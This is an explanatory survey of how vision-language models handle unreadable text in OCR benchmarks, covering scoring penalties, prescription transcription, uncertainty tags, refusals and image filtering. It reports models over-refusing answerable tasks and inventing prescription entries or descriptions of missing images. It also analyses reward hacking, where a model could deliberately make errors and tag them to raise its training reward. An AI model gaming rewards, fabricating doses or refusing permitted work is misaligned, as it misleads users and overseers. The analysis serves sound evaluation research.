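What developers reward partly determines whether a model reports the usual dose when the digits are too faint to read. If a wrong dose scores no lower than a blank, a guess can only help the model's score. Researchers have tried to change this by penalizing wrong answers, testing whether models refuse questions about unreadable text, and letting models mark their guesses.

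### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −c for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect this score from answering:

expected score = p − c × (1 − p)

Answering beats leaving a blank if

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

With c = 0, as on OCRBench, answering is worthwhile if the model has any chance of being right. With c = 1 the model needs to be more than 50 per cent sure, and with c = 3 more than 75 per cent. A similarity score rewards guessing even more than c = 0 does, because "60 mg" scores 0.80 when the prescription says "50 mg", and a blank scores 0.

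A penalty discourages doubtful answers but not necessarily inventions. An example is the earlier reader, who knows that nine in ten prescriptions are for 10 mg and is looking at one for 70 mg.

| First digit | Reader's confidence in its best answer | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly blurred | 50% | Answers | Either | Leaves a blank |
| Badly blurred | 86% | Answers | Answers | Answers |
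| Totally blurred | 90% | Answers | Answers | Answers |

With c = 3, this reader leaves a blank when it can partly see the digit and answers when it can see nothing. Under total blur, a blank would score better than an answer only if c exceeded 9.

A legibility label fixes this. If the benchmark gives the point only when the text is legible and the answer is right, and charges c for every other answer, the model should answer only if

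P(legible and right) > c ÷ (1 + c)

Under total blur the left side is zero, so a model that detects that the digit is unrecoverable gains nothing by answering from its prior. Both rules also assume that a model can estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. The Gemini models that reported high confidence in nearly all their wrong answers about large photographs would answer too often under any moderate penalty.

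### RxScribe Bench

Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) scored blanks and wrong answers separately in *RxScribe Bench*. They collected 200 handwritten prescriptions from outpatient clinics in India, removed the patients' details, and gave each image to four models with an empty form. Each model filled in the form three times per image, starting from scratch each time, for 2,400 runs in all. A program compared the results with forms that people had completed, and no model acted as judge.

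The form covers diagnoses, symptoms, recommended tests and clinic details, and includes a table of medicines. For each medicine, the model gives the name as written, a corrected name if needed, the active ingredient, frequency, duration, dosage form and relation to meals. The table has no column for strength, so a dose such as "50 mg" would presumably appear beside the name.

Annotators gave every field one of four legibility labels. "Clear" fields are easy to read. "Partial" and "Blur" fields are hard to read, but a person could still read them. "Not Visible" fields have nothing on the sheet to report. A model should therefore fill in the first three kinds and leave "Not Visible" fields blank.

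The labels have no category for writing on the page that nobody can read, so the benchmark doesn't test unrecoverable text. The readings of hard fields come from the same images that the models saw, and Somil and colleagues don't mention checking those readings with the doctors. Two annotators agreed on 96 per cent of the data, but they could still have disagreed often on hard fields, which make up only about 8 per cent of the filled-in fields.

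The next table shows four kinds of result. Correctness is an F score, which combines the share of the model's entries that are right with the share of the sheet's entries that the model recovered.

| Model | Correctness | Hard fields attempted | Clear fields attempted | Empty fields left blank | Fabrications per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 68.1% | 77.8% | 88.7% | 92.6% | 2.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 80.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% | 3.06 |
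| Muse Spark 1.2 | 64.5% | 75.8% | 85.8% | 91.3% | 2.28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.7% | 80.1% | 89.5% | 79.4% | 3.69 |

Gemini and Claude attempted the most hard fields and also filled in the most empty ones. Across its 600 runs, Gemini left 49 fewer hard fields blank than GPT-5.6 did, but it wrote something in 1,087 more fields that should have stayed empty. For Claude, the figures were 40 and 1,483. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, but attempting difficult handwriting and making up entries do seem to go together here.

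**Skipping the hardest fields.** Somil and colleagues calculated accuracy on hard fields in two ways, over all of them and over only those the model answered. The last two columns of the table below apply penalties of 1 and 3 to their published rates, treating partial credit as a share of right answers.

| Model | All hard fields | Answered fields only | Points per 100 hard fields, c = 1 | Points per 100 hard fields, c = 3 |
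|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 49.2% | 63.3% | 20.6 | −36.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 63.3% | 21.4 | −37.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 48.1% | 63.4% | 20.4 | −35.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 57.9% | 12.6 | −54.9 |

Muse Spark ranks first by a narrow margin if only answered fields count, and third if all fields do. It skipped more hard fields than any other model, which raised its average if those were the ones it found most difficult. A model could score 100 per cent by answering one easy field correctly and leaving the rest blank. Somil and colleagues therefore treat the score over all hard fields as the main one, and publish each model's attempt rates beside it.

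With c = 3, all four models score below zero, so each would have done better to leave every hard field blank. They were right on 58 to 63 per cent of the hard fields they answered, but needed 75 per cent to break even at this penalty. Gemini scores highest with c = 0 (the first column) and Muse Spark with c = 3, so which model is best at hard handwriting depends on how much worse a wrong entry is than a missing one.

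The benchmark sorts fabrications by how much harm they could do. Medicine fabrications, the most dangerous kind, ranged from 446 for Muse Spark to 600 for GPT-5.6. In most of them, the model entered the wrong active ingredient for a medicine that was on the sheet, rather than making up a drug. Indian prescriptions usually give only a brand name, so the model has to supply the ingredient from its knowledge of drugs.

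Somil and colleagues attribute these errors to gaps in that knowledge. Some could also begin with a misreading, since a model that mistakes one brand for another may then give the correct ingredient for the wrong brand. The paper doesn't report how often the brand name was right when the ingredient was wrong, which would separate the two causes. In either case, the count is weak evidence of invention in this report's sense, because the model was asked for something that the image doesn't contain.

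RxScribe Bench counts a made-up entry as a fabrication only when the field is empty, so it doesn't distinguish misreading from invention where the handwriting is difficult. If a smudged entry says "twice daily" and the model answers "once daily", the program records a wrong value whether the model misread the entry or made up the answer.

All four models also scored 20 to 29 points lower on medicines than on the rest of the sheet. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which is all-or-nothing for safety-relevant medicine entries and gives partial credit elsewhere.

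### Marking a guess instead of withholding it

If a model leaves unclear text blank, the reader loses whatever the model could make out, and if it guesses without marking the guess, the reader can't tell that the text is uncertain. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, trained models to transcribe the whole text and put uncertainty tags around the parts they classify as unreliable. Someone reading the transcription of a blurred prescription would see "10" tagged as uncertain, and could look at the original or call the doctor.

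According to Paper Notes' summary of the study, *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, the model should tag text that it has probably got wrong, however the image looks. If a word is badly blurred but the model completes it correctly from context, the word should have no tag. The tags therefore warn that text may be wrong, not that it is poorly grounded in the image, so a lucky guess at a dose should ideally carry no warning.

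A program scores the tags by lining up the output with the reference transcription. Precision is the share of tagged words that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong words that are tagged. A missing word counts as tagged if there is a tag right next to the gap. The F1 score combines precision and recall.

The test set, Blur-OCR, has 2,048 page images made from Project Gutenberg books, with artificial noise, blur, low resolution, background textures and covered areas. The table gives results for whole words.

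| System | Tag F1 | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.039 | 0.734 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.163 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.205 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, flagged by the spread of its token probabilities | 0.410 | 0.840 |
| Five models compared with one another | 0.491 | 0.826 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to tag | 0.685 | 0.839 |

The trained model's recall was 0.620 and its F1 was 0.685, which implies a precision of about 0.77. On a 1,000-word page, about 161 words would be wrong. The model would tag about 100 of them and miss the other 61, and it would also tag about 30 correct words. About 7 per cent of the untagged words would be wrong, compared with 16 per cent of all words on the page. The tags would therefore help, but a reader would still need to check an untagged detail such as a dose.

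**How the training discourages cheating.** Guan and colleagues first ran an untrained model on damaged images, found its errors by comparison with the reference, and put tags around them. The model learned from these tagged copies of its own output. Without this stage, reinforcement learning produced almost no useful tags (an F1 of 0.009). They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 107,520 images, with a reward that has two parts:

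reward = (1 − e) + 0.9 × d × e × F

Here e is the error rate and F is a tag score that weights precision more than recall. The factor d is normally 1 but drops to 0.5 if the output and the reference differ greatly in length. Without this penalty, a model could leave out a long passage beside a tag and get credit for marking the gap. When the researchers removed the penalty, word accuracy fell to 0.782.

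Setting the factor to 0.9 rather than 1 also prevents a model from earning the full reward by getting every word wrong and tagging them all. With 0.9, perfect tagging earns 1 − 0.1e, so the maximum reward always rises as errors fall. In a test with the factor set to 1, tag F1 rose to 0.811 while word accuracy fell to 0.767, because the model was producing errors that it could then tag.

Paper Notes concludes that an additional error always lowers the reward, even with a perfect tag. That holds only if the model's other errors are already well tagged. Suppose a page of 100 words has ten errors and no tags, for a reward of 0.90. If the model deliberately gets one more word wrong and tags it, e rises to 0.11, F rises from 0 to 1/3, and the reward becomes 0.89 + 0.9 × 0.11 × 1/3, or about 0.92. The trained model was about as accurate as the untrained one, so it doesn't seem to have used this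 strategy much, but the formula allows it.

The first part of the reward still favours guessing. A wrong word and a missing word each count as one edit, so a guess never scores worse than a gap. The training keeps that incentive and adds a reason to mark the guess. It is unclear how well this carries over to real documents, because all the damage is artificial and the books are old and widely copied. A model may complete a sentence from a famous novel more reliably than one from a doctor's note.

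### Refusing questions that nobody can read

Tags suit damage to a few words, but if a fold hides half of an exam question, the model should decline to transcribe it. In *MathDoc*, Zhou, Tuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using 3,609 questions from photographed high school mathematics papers. Experts marked 673 of them as unreadable because handwriting, stains or folds had hidden essential text or the edge of the photograph had cut it off. Unlike with the hard fields in RxScribe Bench, people agreed that the content of these questions was lost.

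The table shows some of the results for multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Similarity of extracted text | Unreadable questions refused | Refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 51% | 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.85 | 14% | 52% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | 0.74 | 36% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 0.48 | 40% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 25% | 16% |

Qwen3-VL-30B was the best at extracting readable questions and the least likely to refuse unreadable ones. It still ranked second overall on multiple-choice questions, because refusal makes up only a third of the final score. A developer choosing by that ranking could pick a model that transcribes six out of seven unreadable questions.

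Zhou and colleagues count a blank answer as a refusal, so a model that misses a question is scored as if it had marked the question unreadable. This probably explains much of DeepSeek-OCR's 40 per cent. More than three-quarters of its refusals were for questions that people could read. About 18 per cent of the multiple-choice questions are unreadable, so if a model skipped questions at random, about that share of its refusals would be justified, slightly more than for GPT-4o.

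Two smaller experiments suggest that models often fail to notice the damage on a crowded page. In one, the researchers cropped 50 questions from their pages and erased increasing amounts of the text. Qwen3-VL-30B, which had refused least often on full pages, refused to answer half of the questions once 20 per cent of the text was gone. Two smaller models reached that rate only at 40 per cent.

In the other experiment, they showed models 110 unreadable questions, first on the full page and then as separate crops. Qwen3-VL-8B explicitly refused only 2 of the 110 in both forms. Cropping led to many more explicit refusals, but some of these replaced blank answers that the main benchmark already counts as refusals. The experiment also had no readable questions, so it can't rule out that cropping made the models more cautious in general.

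**Refusing for the wrong reason.** *Beyond Blind Compliance* requires models to refuse impossible tasks and give the reason. In 200 of its 1,600 impossible tasks, blur or noise makes the necessary text unreadable, and in another 200 something covers it. The rest have other problems, such as a false claim about the image or a missing unit. The benchmark also includes 200 answerable tasks to detect models that refuse too much. Each model attempted every task twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an instruction to check first whether it could complete the task.

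| Model | Blurred text: refused, ordinary prompt | Same, told to check | Covered text: refused, ordinary prompt | Same, told to check | Covered text: refused for the right reason, told to check | Answerable tasks refused, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51% | 98% | 13% | 83% | 50% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 95% | 5% | 68% | 49% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 28% | 99% | 3% | 88% | 51% | 15% |
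| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 10% | 99.5% | 5% | 99% | 60% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 41% | 16% | 40% | 3% | 80% |

With the ordinary prompt, most models answered questions about text they couldn't have read. The instruction to check greatly reduced these answers, so failure to detect damage can't be the only cause. The models had more trouble with covered text than with blur, perhaps because a covered area can look like part of the layout.

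Many of the additional refusals came with a wrong explanation. For example, GPT-5 rejected a question about an "Economist's Commentary" that the document didn't contain, but gave illegible text as the reason. A user who believed this might look for a better scan, which wouldn't help. In the most extreme case, Gemini 3.1 Pro, when told to check, refused 80 per cent of the answerable tasks and only 41 per cent of those with blurred text, so its refusals were no use as a sign of unreadable text.

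Changing the prompt wording has much the same effect as changing c. A milder instruction, to check only if needed, cut GPT-4o's refusals of answerable tasks from 15.5 to 2.5 per cent, but also cut its detection of impossible ones from 81 to 61 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on both measures under the milder instruction, refusing 19.5 per cent of answerable tasks and 81 per cent of impossible ones, so the stricter wording had evidently made it worse at telling the two apart.

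All the refusal rates may be somewhat too high. GPT-4o judged the responses, and in the check against human ratings it labeled 136 as refusals, while people labeled 101. Based on the published agreement rate, about 38 of the 41 disagreements were responses that only GPT-4o labeled as refusals.

### Predicting errors from internal signals

A model's internal signals may indicate uncertainty even when its answer doesn't. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) trained latent representation probes to predict from these signals whether the answer is right. If the probe predicts an error, the system withholds the answer.

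Their most accurate version works in four steps:

1. The vision-language model answers a question about text in an image, and the researchers save its internal signals at every layer, averaged over the words of the answer.
2. A small neural network for each layer learns to predict from those signals how correct the answer was, using questions with known answers.
3. The researchers keep the five layers whose networks do best on a separate set of questions.
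4. For a new answer, the five networks vote on whether to show it.

The test covered Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-12B. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions, where a correct decision either shows a right answer or withholds a wrong one. HierText consists of photographs of scenes and documents.

| Method | Qwen, OCRBench v2 | Qwen, HierText | Gemma, OCRBench v2 | Gemma, HierText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
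| Telling the model to say "I don't know" if unsure | 41.8 | 42.7 | 45.3 | 44.9 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 66.5 | 66.3 | 70.0 | 69.0 |
| Agreement among five answers | 67.7 | 62.5 | 74.3 | 77.1 |
| Model trained as a judge | 76.8 | 74.9 | 76.0 | 63.2 |
| Probes on internal signals | 78.9 | 70.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |

Asking the models to say "I don't know" barely worked, and Qwen apparently never used the option. The probes were the best method on OCRBench v2 but not on HierText. Averaged over all four datasets, they beat the best alternative by 2.8 percentage points for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma. This is much less than the 7.6 per cent in the abstract suggests.

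Yao and colleagues also score each system with the c = 1 rule. On OCRBench v2, Qwen gets −0.16 points per question if it answers everything, because it is wrong more often than right. It gets +0.23 if the probes decide when it answers. But their version of the rule gives partial credit. If a dataset scored "60 mg" as 80 per cent similar to "50 mg", answering with the wrong dose would earn 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 points.

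Probes trained on one dataset don't always work on another. Yao and colleagues trained probes for Qwen on charts, maps and web pages, then tested them on the other three datasets. The probes made the right decision only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for agreement among five answers. Probes trained on the more varied OCRBench v2 were right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for agreement. Probes also need access to the model's internal signals, which most commercial services don't provide.

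It is unclear what the probes detect. Yao and colleagues tested them on images with masked text or added noise, questions about text that doesn't exist, and answers they had forced to begin with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". The probes made the right decision 82.5 per cent of the time on average, which the researchers took as evidence of a general uncertainty signal. But masking and false questions probably make most answers wrong, so a probe that withheld nearly every answer would also do well on those tests. The forced phrase shows that the probes can respond to the answer's wording as well as to the image.

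In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five other detectors based on internal signals and found a similar shortcut in four of them. Models tend to mention objects that aren't in the image towards the end of a caption, so a detector that uses only a word's position does almost as well as the best of the five. On average, it ranked a hallucinated object above a real one 80.5 per cent of the time, compared with 81.3 per cent for the best detector.

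To test whether the detectors relied on position, Chen and colleagues either deleted the sentences before an object, so that it appeared earlier in the caption, or replaced them with uninformative ones that kept it in place. In one model, position accounted for more than 90 per cent of the change in two attention-based detectors' scores. These results concern objects in captions, and the study did not test Yao's trained probes. But a detector could also rely on position in a long transcription, because models that get stuck in a loop usually do so late in the output.

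Even a probe without such shortcuts would have learned to predict correctness. If a model guesses "10 mg" under total blur, nine in ten of those guesses match the reference, so the probe learns to classify them as correct. Labels that record whether the image supports the answer would train the probe to predict that support instead.

### Should a model fill in missing letters?

Researchers disagree about what a model should write when part of a word is missing. Suppose a prescription has two letters of the drug's name and the first digit of the dose completely covered, and only one known drug fits the remaining letters. The benchmarks' rules require different answers for this prescription.

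| Benchmark | Drug's name | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| KIE-HVQA | Leave gaps for the covered letters | Leave a gap |
| RxScribe Bench | Write the full name | Not tested |
| SciFigBench | Infer the name from context | State that it is unreadable |
| Blur-OCR | Write the full name, without a tag if it is right | Write a guess, with a tag if it is wrong |

In KIE-HVQA, He and colleagues also want models to transcribe partly hidden letters, so they disagree with RxScribe Bench only about letters with no visible strokes. Somil and colleagues label each field as a whole, so a model loses marks for leaving a name blank if an annotator can work it out.

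The argument for leaving gaps is that a transcription records what the page shows. Once a model has filled a gap, later readers can't tell the inferred letters from the visible ones, so they can't reconsider the inference. Leaving gaps suits archives, legal evidence, account numbers and personal names, where an unusual spelling may be the important detail. In the Berrutti Archive, a historian who saw a gap in a name would know to check the microfilm.

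But strictly requiring models to leave unreadable text blank can discard good evidence. Oamen and colleagues count a chart label as inferable if, for instance, its colour matches a labelled line elsewhere in the figure. A model that leaves such a label blank has failed to use the image. Inferring text from context suits tasks such as shopping with smart glasses or interpreting a chart, provided the context leaves only one possible answer.

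Penalising blanks suits a test of reading ability on text that people have managed to read. It also suits a pharmacy where staff check every entry against the prescription, because they are likely to catch a wrong entry but may not notice a missing medicine. It would be a poor rule for a system that passes doses on unchecked or a benchmark that might include unrecoverable text. Marked guesses also depend on someone having time to check them, which on Blur-OCR would mean checking about 130 tagged words for every 1,000.

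A form can avoid much of the dispute by separating the visible text from the inference. RxScribe Bench already does this for medicines, with one column for the name as written and another for a corrected reading. If the first column allowed gaps, a model could enter the legible letters there and the likely drug in the second. For the dose, the first column would have a gap in place of the digit, and a scoring rule could give no credit for a number in the second unless something else on the page supported it.

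## Which images to keep, and what each filter hides

Most researchers remove some images before they score any model, often for good reasons. The reference transcription may be wrong, or the image may be too blurred for anyone to check an answer. But removing an image also removes the evidence of what models do with it, and the final score doesn't show that anything is missing. For example, a scoring rule can't penalise a model for making up the dose on a smudged prescription if that prescription is no longer in the benchmark.

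### One model under four rules

Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 text regions, of which 700 are legible, 200 partly legible and 100 unrecoverable. The researchers know the original text of every region. A model makes 14 errors on the legible regions and 60 on the partly legible ones. On the unrecoverable regions, it invents 80 answers, 10 of which happen to match the original, and abstains on the other 20.

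| Rule | Regions scored | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only legible text | 700 | 14 | 2.0% |
| Drop unrecoverable text | 900 | 14 + 60 = 74 | 8.2% |
| Score everything against the originals | 1,000 | 14 + 60 + 70 + 20 = 164 | 16.4% |

The third rule counts the 20 abstentions as errors and the 10 lucky guesses as correct, so it scores 30 of the 100 unrecoverable regions wrongly. A fourth rule reports the groups separately. The model then has an error rate of 2 per cent on legible text and 30 per cent on partly legible text, and it invents an answer for 80 per cent of unrecoverable text.

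Suppose a second model reads equally well but abstains on all 100 unrecoverable regions. The first two rules give it the same score as the first model. The third gives it an error rate of 17.4 per cent, which ranks it below the first model, which made up 80 answers. Only the fourth rule shows that the second model is safer.

A combined rate also depends on the mix of images. With 400 partly legible regions instead of 200, the same model would have an error rate of 12.2 per cent under the second rule, although its reading hadn't changed. The mix can affect which kind of system looks competitive. On the filmed objects that Tang and Shin collected, Google Vision, a dedicated OCR service, kept up with vision-language models only on the sharp close frames.

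*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) measured the effect of dropping unreadable images from PureDocBench. The benchmark has 1,475 computer-generated pages, each in a clean version, a digitally damaged version and a recaptured version, such as a phone photograph of a printout. The researchers selected the 492 pages that were more than twice as tall as wide, because fitting a long page into one photograph shrinks its print. Two annotators examined all three versions of these pages at full resolution. They couldn't reliably check the text against the reference in 83 of the 1,475 recaptured images (5.63 per cent). The other two versions of those 83 pages were readable.

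Removing those 83 images raised the scores of 51 models on recaptured pages by an average of 2.32 points out of 100. It hardly changed the ranking, with no model moving more than two places. The small average rise hides how much worse the models did on the removed images. If every page counts equally, they scored about 41 points lower on those images than on the rest.

By the same calculation, Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best model on recaptured pages, scores about 49 points on images that the annotators couldn't verify. This estimate is rough because the score also covers tables and formulas, which not every page contains. Some of the 49 points probably come from large headings and table layouts that survived the recapture, and some may come from likely text that the model filled in. A label for the whole page can't separate the two. The audit also skipped pages of ordinary shape, so the benchmark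 may contain other unreadable images.

### Items that every model fails

Checking hundreds of images by hand is slow, so some researchers use the models' failures to find bad images. Taken to the extreme, this is circular. If a curator removed every region that the model in the invented example got wrong or left blank, the model would score 100 per cent on the remaining 836 regions, including ten where it made a lucky guess about unrecoverable text.

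Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, used a more careful version to build DatBench from 33 existing datasets. They ran 27 models of 1 to 10 billion parameters and flagged an item only if all 27 got it wrong. They then gave GPT-5.2 the image, question and reference answer for each flagged item, and discarded the item if GPT-5.2 marked the question as ambiguous, the reference as wrong or the resolution as too low.

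The prompt told GPT-5.2 to mark an item as invalid when in doubt. Joshi and colleagues had far more items than they needed, so they preferred losing a valid hard question to keeping a faulty one that would penalise correct answers. Separately, they removed questions that models could answer without the image. The table shows the losses from both filters for some of the nine capabilities.

| Capability | Discarded after GPT-5.2's check | Discarded as answerable without the image |
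|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | 42.07% | 18.98% |
| Documents | 5.13% | 40.39% |
| Diagrams and tables | 4.86% | 16.43% |
| Charts | 3.45% | 47.95% |
| Text in everyday scenes | 2.65% | 43.27% |
| All nine capabilities | 3.04% | 53.95% |

The two columns can't be added because both are shares of roughly the whole pool, and some items may have failed both tests. Joshi and colleagues attribute the large loss in spatial reasoning mainly to low resolution. But in their counts, GPT-5.2 labelled half of the discarded spatial items as low resolution and over 90 per cent as ambiguous (an item could have several labels).

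All but two of the 5,533 discarded document items come from OCR-VQA, a set of questions about book covers. That total excludes OCRBench v2, which lost another 533 of its 10,000 items. GPT-5.2 rejected 91 per cent of the suspect items from OCR-VQA but only 39 per cent of those from OCRBench v2, so the loss depends heavily on the dataset.

DatBench keeps an item that all 27 small models fail if GPT-5.2 can confirm that the reference answer is right. The filter is therefore most likely to delete real perception failures when people can read the text and GPT-5.2 can't. In SquintBench, for example, people read nearly all of the text hidden in profile pictures, while even large models read little of it. If those pictures had been in the pool, all the small models would probably have failed many of them. GPT-5.2 might then have found no text and rejected the items, because its prompt lists "details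 not present in the image" as a reason to do so. Those rejections would have removed the clearest evidence of a gap between human and machine reading.

Having the reference answer may help a judge find faint text, but it may also lead the judge to accept a reading that the image doesn't support. The published counts don't show how many of the discarded items a person could have read. People could estimate this by checking a random sample of those items.

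The filter can also miss unrecoverable text, because one correct answer out of 27 exempts an item from inspection. If each model has a 10 per cent chance of a lucky guess, as in the invented example, and the models guess independently, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or 94 per cent. If all the models make the same guess, the chance is 10 per cent. Real models fall between these extremes, so the filter misses unrecoverable text most often where their guesses vary most.

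In the document and scene-text datasets, including OCRBench v2, GPT-5.2 marked 819 items as too low in resolution. These items are the most likely to contain unrecoverable text, but DatBench discards them, so it can't show whether models invent answers to them. If people confirmed that the text was unrecoverable, the items could form a sizeable abstention test.

The final selection step favours items that strong models get right and weak models get wrong. Items that every model fails can't separate models, so Joshi and colleagues reserved up to a fifth of each subset for those that GPT-5.2 had verified. Items on which weaker models do better than stronger ones come last because the researchers regard them as noise. Many probably are, but a photograph of an "MMOTEL" sign would produce the same pattern if weaker models copied the sign exactly and stronger ones corrected the spelling.

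Researchers filtered by model failure before vision-language models were common. For the *Brno Mobile OCR Dataset*, Kišš, Hradiš and Kodym (2019) used 23 phones and tablets to collect 19,725 photographs of 2,113 pages whose text was known. Software matched each line in a photograph to the original text, but some matches were wrong. To find these errors, they trained a recogniser on all the lines and removed 18,495 that it still read badly. Heavy blur can also make a recogniser fail, so this filter could have removed correctly matched lines that were hard to read.

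The same recogniser also set the dataset's difficulty levels. The 20,249 "hard" lines are those in which it got at least 20 per cent of the characters wrong. The filter removed almost as many lines. If most of the removed lines were correctly matched but blurred, the filter discarded nearly half of the hardest text.

Kišš and colleagues also used a filter that carries less risk. Before matching any photographs, they ran two OCR programs on the clean pages and kept only the lines on which the two agreed. This discarded 58 per cent of the lines, probably including many with unusual symbols, but it can't have favoured sharp photographs because it didn't depend on how the photographs turned out.

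### Automatic image-quality gates

A quality gate rejects an image if some measured property of it falls below a threshold, without using the models' answers. For OCR-Robust, Cheng and colleagues required images to have at least 224 by 224 pixels and a root-mean-square contrast above 15. This contrast is the standard deviation of the pixels' brightness, which usually runs from 0 for black to 255 for white.

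Such a gate can reject readable text and accept unreadable text. A white page with black ink on 0.3 per cent of its pixels has a contrast of about 14, so it fails even if its single line of print is sharp. A smudged white prescription on a dark table passes easily. Cheng and colleagues state that the file checks for SceneFaith, their other benchmark, "confirm pixel integrity, not readability".

A common test for blur uses the Laplacian filter, which measures how much each pixel's brightness differs from its neighbours'. Sharp edges produce large values and blur shrinks them, so low variance in these values across the image suggests blur. But a nearly blank form can also have low variance, even in perfect focus, because it has few edges. A patterned tablecloth can raise the variance of a photograph even when the writing is blurred.

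Tran Thanh (2026), in *Edges Before Embeddings*, trained a small neural network to detect blur better. It takes the colour image and a map of its Laplacian values, and estimates the probability that the image is sharp and the probability that it is blurred. If neither reaches 0.60, it returns "uncertain", and a person or a larger model can decide instead. It detected 96 per cent of the blurred test images, and almost all the images it classified as blurred were in fact blurred.

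Those images were frames from GoPro videos with motion blur, and Tran Thanh did not test the gate on documents. The gate would have trouble with small print because it shrinks every image to a square between 256 and 512 pixels a side. In a phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, a digit 7 pixels tall would shrink to about one pixel at best. The gate can detect camera shake across the whole photograph, but it can't detect whether the dose is readable.

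Even a perfect measure of sharpness wouldn't measure legibility. The same blur can leave a heading readable but make a dose in smaller type below it unreadable. A sharp image can also have a coffee stain covering the text. In SquintBench, blurring the pictures made the hidden text easier for a model to read.

**A blur gate misses some kinds of damage.** In *Losing the Plot*, Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) asked three models to find the incorrect statement about each of 100 charts, then damaged the charts in various ways. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 100, followed in brackets by the number of responses that reported a quality problem or asked for clarification. The researchers counted these responses for every kind of damage except covering.

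| Damage | ChatGPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| Strong defocus blur | 54 (20) | 51 (9) | 50 (11) |
| Strong motion blur | 49 (6) | 45 (25) | 77 (0) |
| Strong pixelation | 55 (0) | 72 (0) | 79 (0) |
| Important areas covered | 60 | 65 | 76 |

The models sometimes reported blur but never pixelation. When the researchers covered important labels and other key areas, up to 7 per cent of the chart, the models often answered without mentioning that anything was missing. A filter that detects only blur would therefore remove the images on which models are most likely to report a problem and keep some on which they are least likely to report one.

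Shin and colleagues suggest filtering charts with ARNIQA, a learned image-quality score, because it fell as damage increased. They also suggest training a separate detector for covered areas. Filtering by score requires a threshold, and the right one depends on which person or model is reading. *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (2025) compared quality scores with reading errors on noisy clinical reports. PaddleOCR's word error rate had a moderate correlation of 0.44 with NIQE, a widely used quality score. For several other models, the correlations were low and not statistically significant, so a threshold chosen for PaddleOCR might discard reports that those models read well.

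Scoring the text instead of the whole picture helps with some of this. Koltsov, Gushchin and colleagues (2026), in *TIQA*, trained a model to predict how people rate the appearance of text in AI-generated pictures. Its scores correlated at 0.94 with the human ratings on cropped text. The raters ignored spelling as far as they could, so a cleanly drawn "MMOTEL" should score well, which is what a reading benchmark needs. But the ratings concern malformed letters, not camera blur. They also measure appearance rather than legibility, so a neat stroke that could be a 1 or a 7 may score higher than an ugly, broken 7 that is unmistakable.

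A filter that decides which images to keep should at least examine the image rather than the transcription. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how its developers turned PDF pages into training text. The OCR model sometimes wrote text for empty pages, so they rejected blank and faded pages by searching the page image for shapes that resemble printed characters. A filter that checked only whether the transcription was fluent could have let the invented text through.

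### Questions that need no image

The opposite filter removes items that are too easy because a model can answer them without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) withheld the images and videos from six general and medical benchmarks, and four leading models kept, on average, 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy.

The researchers also wrote 200 questions about images that didn't exist. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, and transcribed a non-existent note as a reminder about the expiry date of milk. These answers were entirely invented, because there was no image to misread.

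To find questions that models can answer without the image, it is better to leave out the image and keep the ordinary prompt than to ask for a guess. When GPT-5.1 was told that the image was missing and asked to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the comparison. A curator who asks models to guess will therefore miss some of these questions.

Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 23 to 26 per cent of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models on two of the benchmarks. They warn against comparing the new scores with those of models that weren't used in the filtering.

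Lucky guesses account for part of the loss. If three models guess at random among four options, at least one will be right on 58 per cent of the questions (1 − (3/4)³). On MMMU-Pro, which had four options in this study, the filter removed 75 per cent. Each model got 45 to 50 per cent right without the images, far above chance, so many questions contain clues to the answer. But the filter can't separate those from questions that a model happened to guess. Joshi and colleagues allowed for luck by setting higher thresholds for multiple-choice questions. For most open-ended datasets, they removed an item if even one of the 27 models answered it correctly without the image.

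Removing questions that a model can answer without the image can distort a test of reading. Suppose a benchmark has 100 clear images of prescriptions for one drug, 90 for 10 mg and ten for 70 mg, and each question names the drug. Without the images, a model answers "10 mg" every time, so the filter removes all 90 prescriptions for the usual dose. A model that always answers "70 mg" without looking would then score 100 per cent, as would a model that reads every digit correctly. Keeping all 100 images and reporting the scores for each dose separately would reveal the difference.

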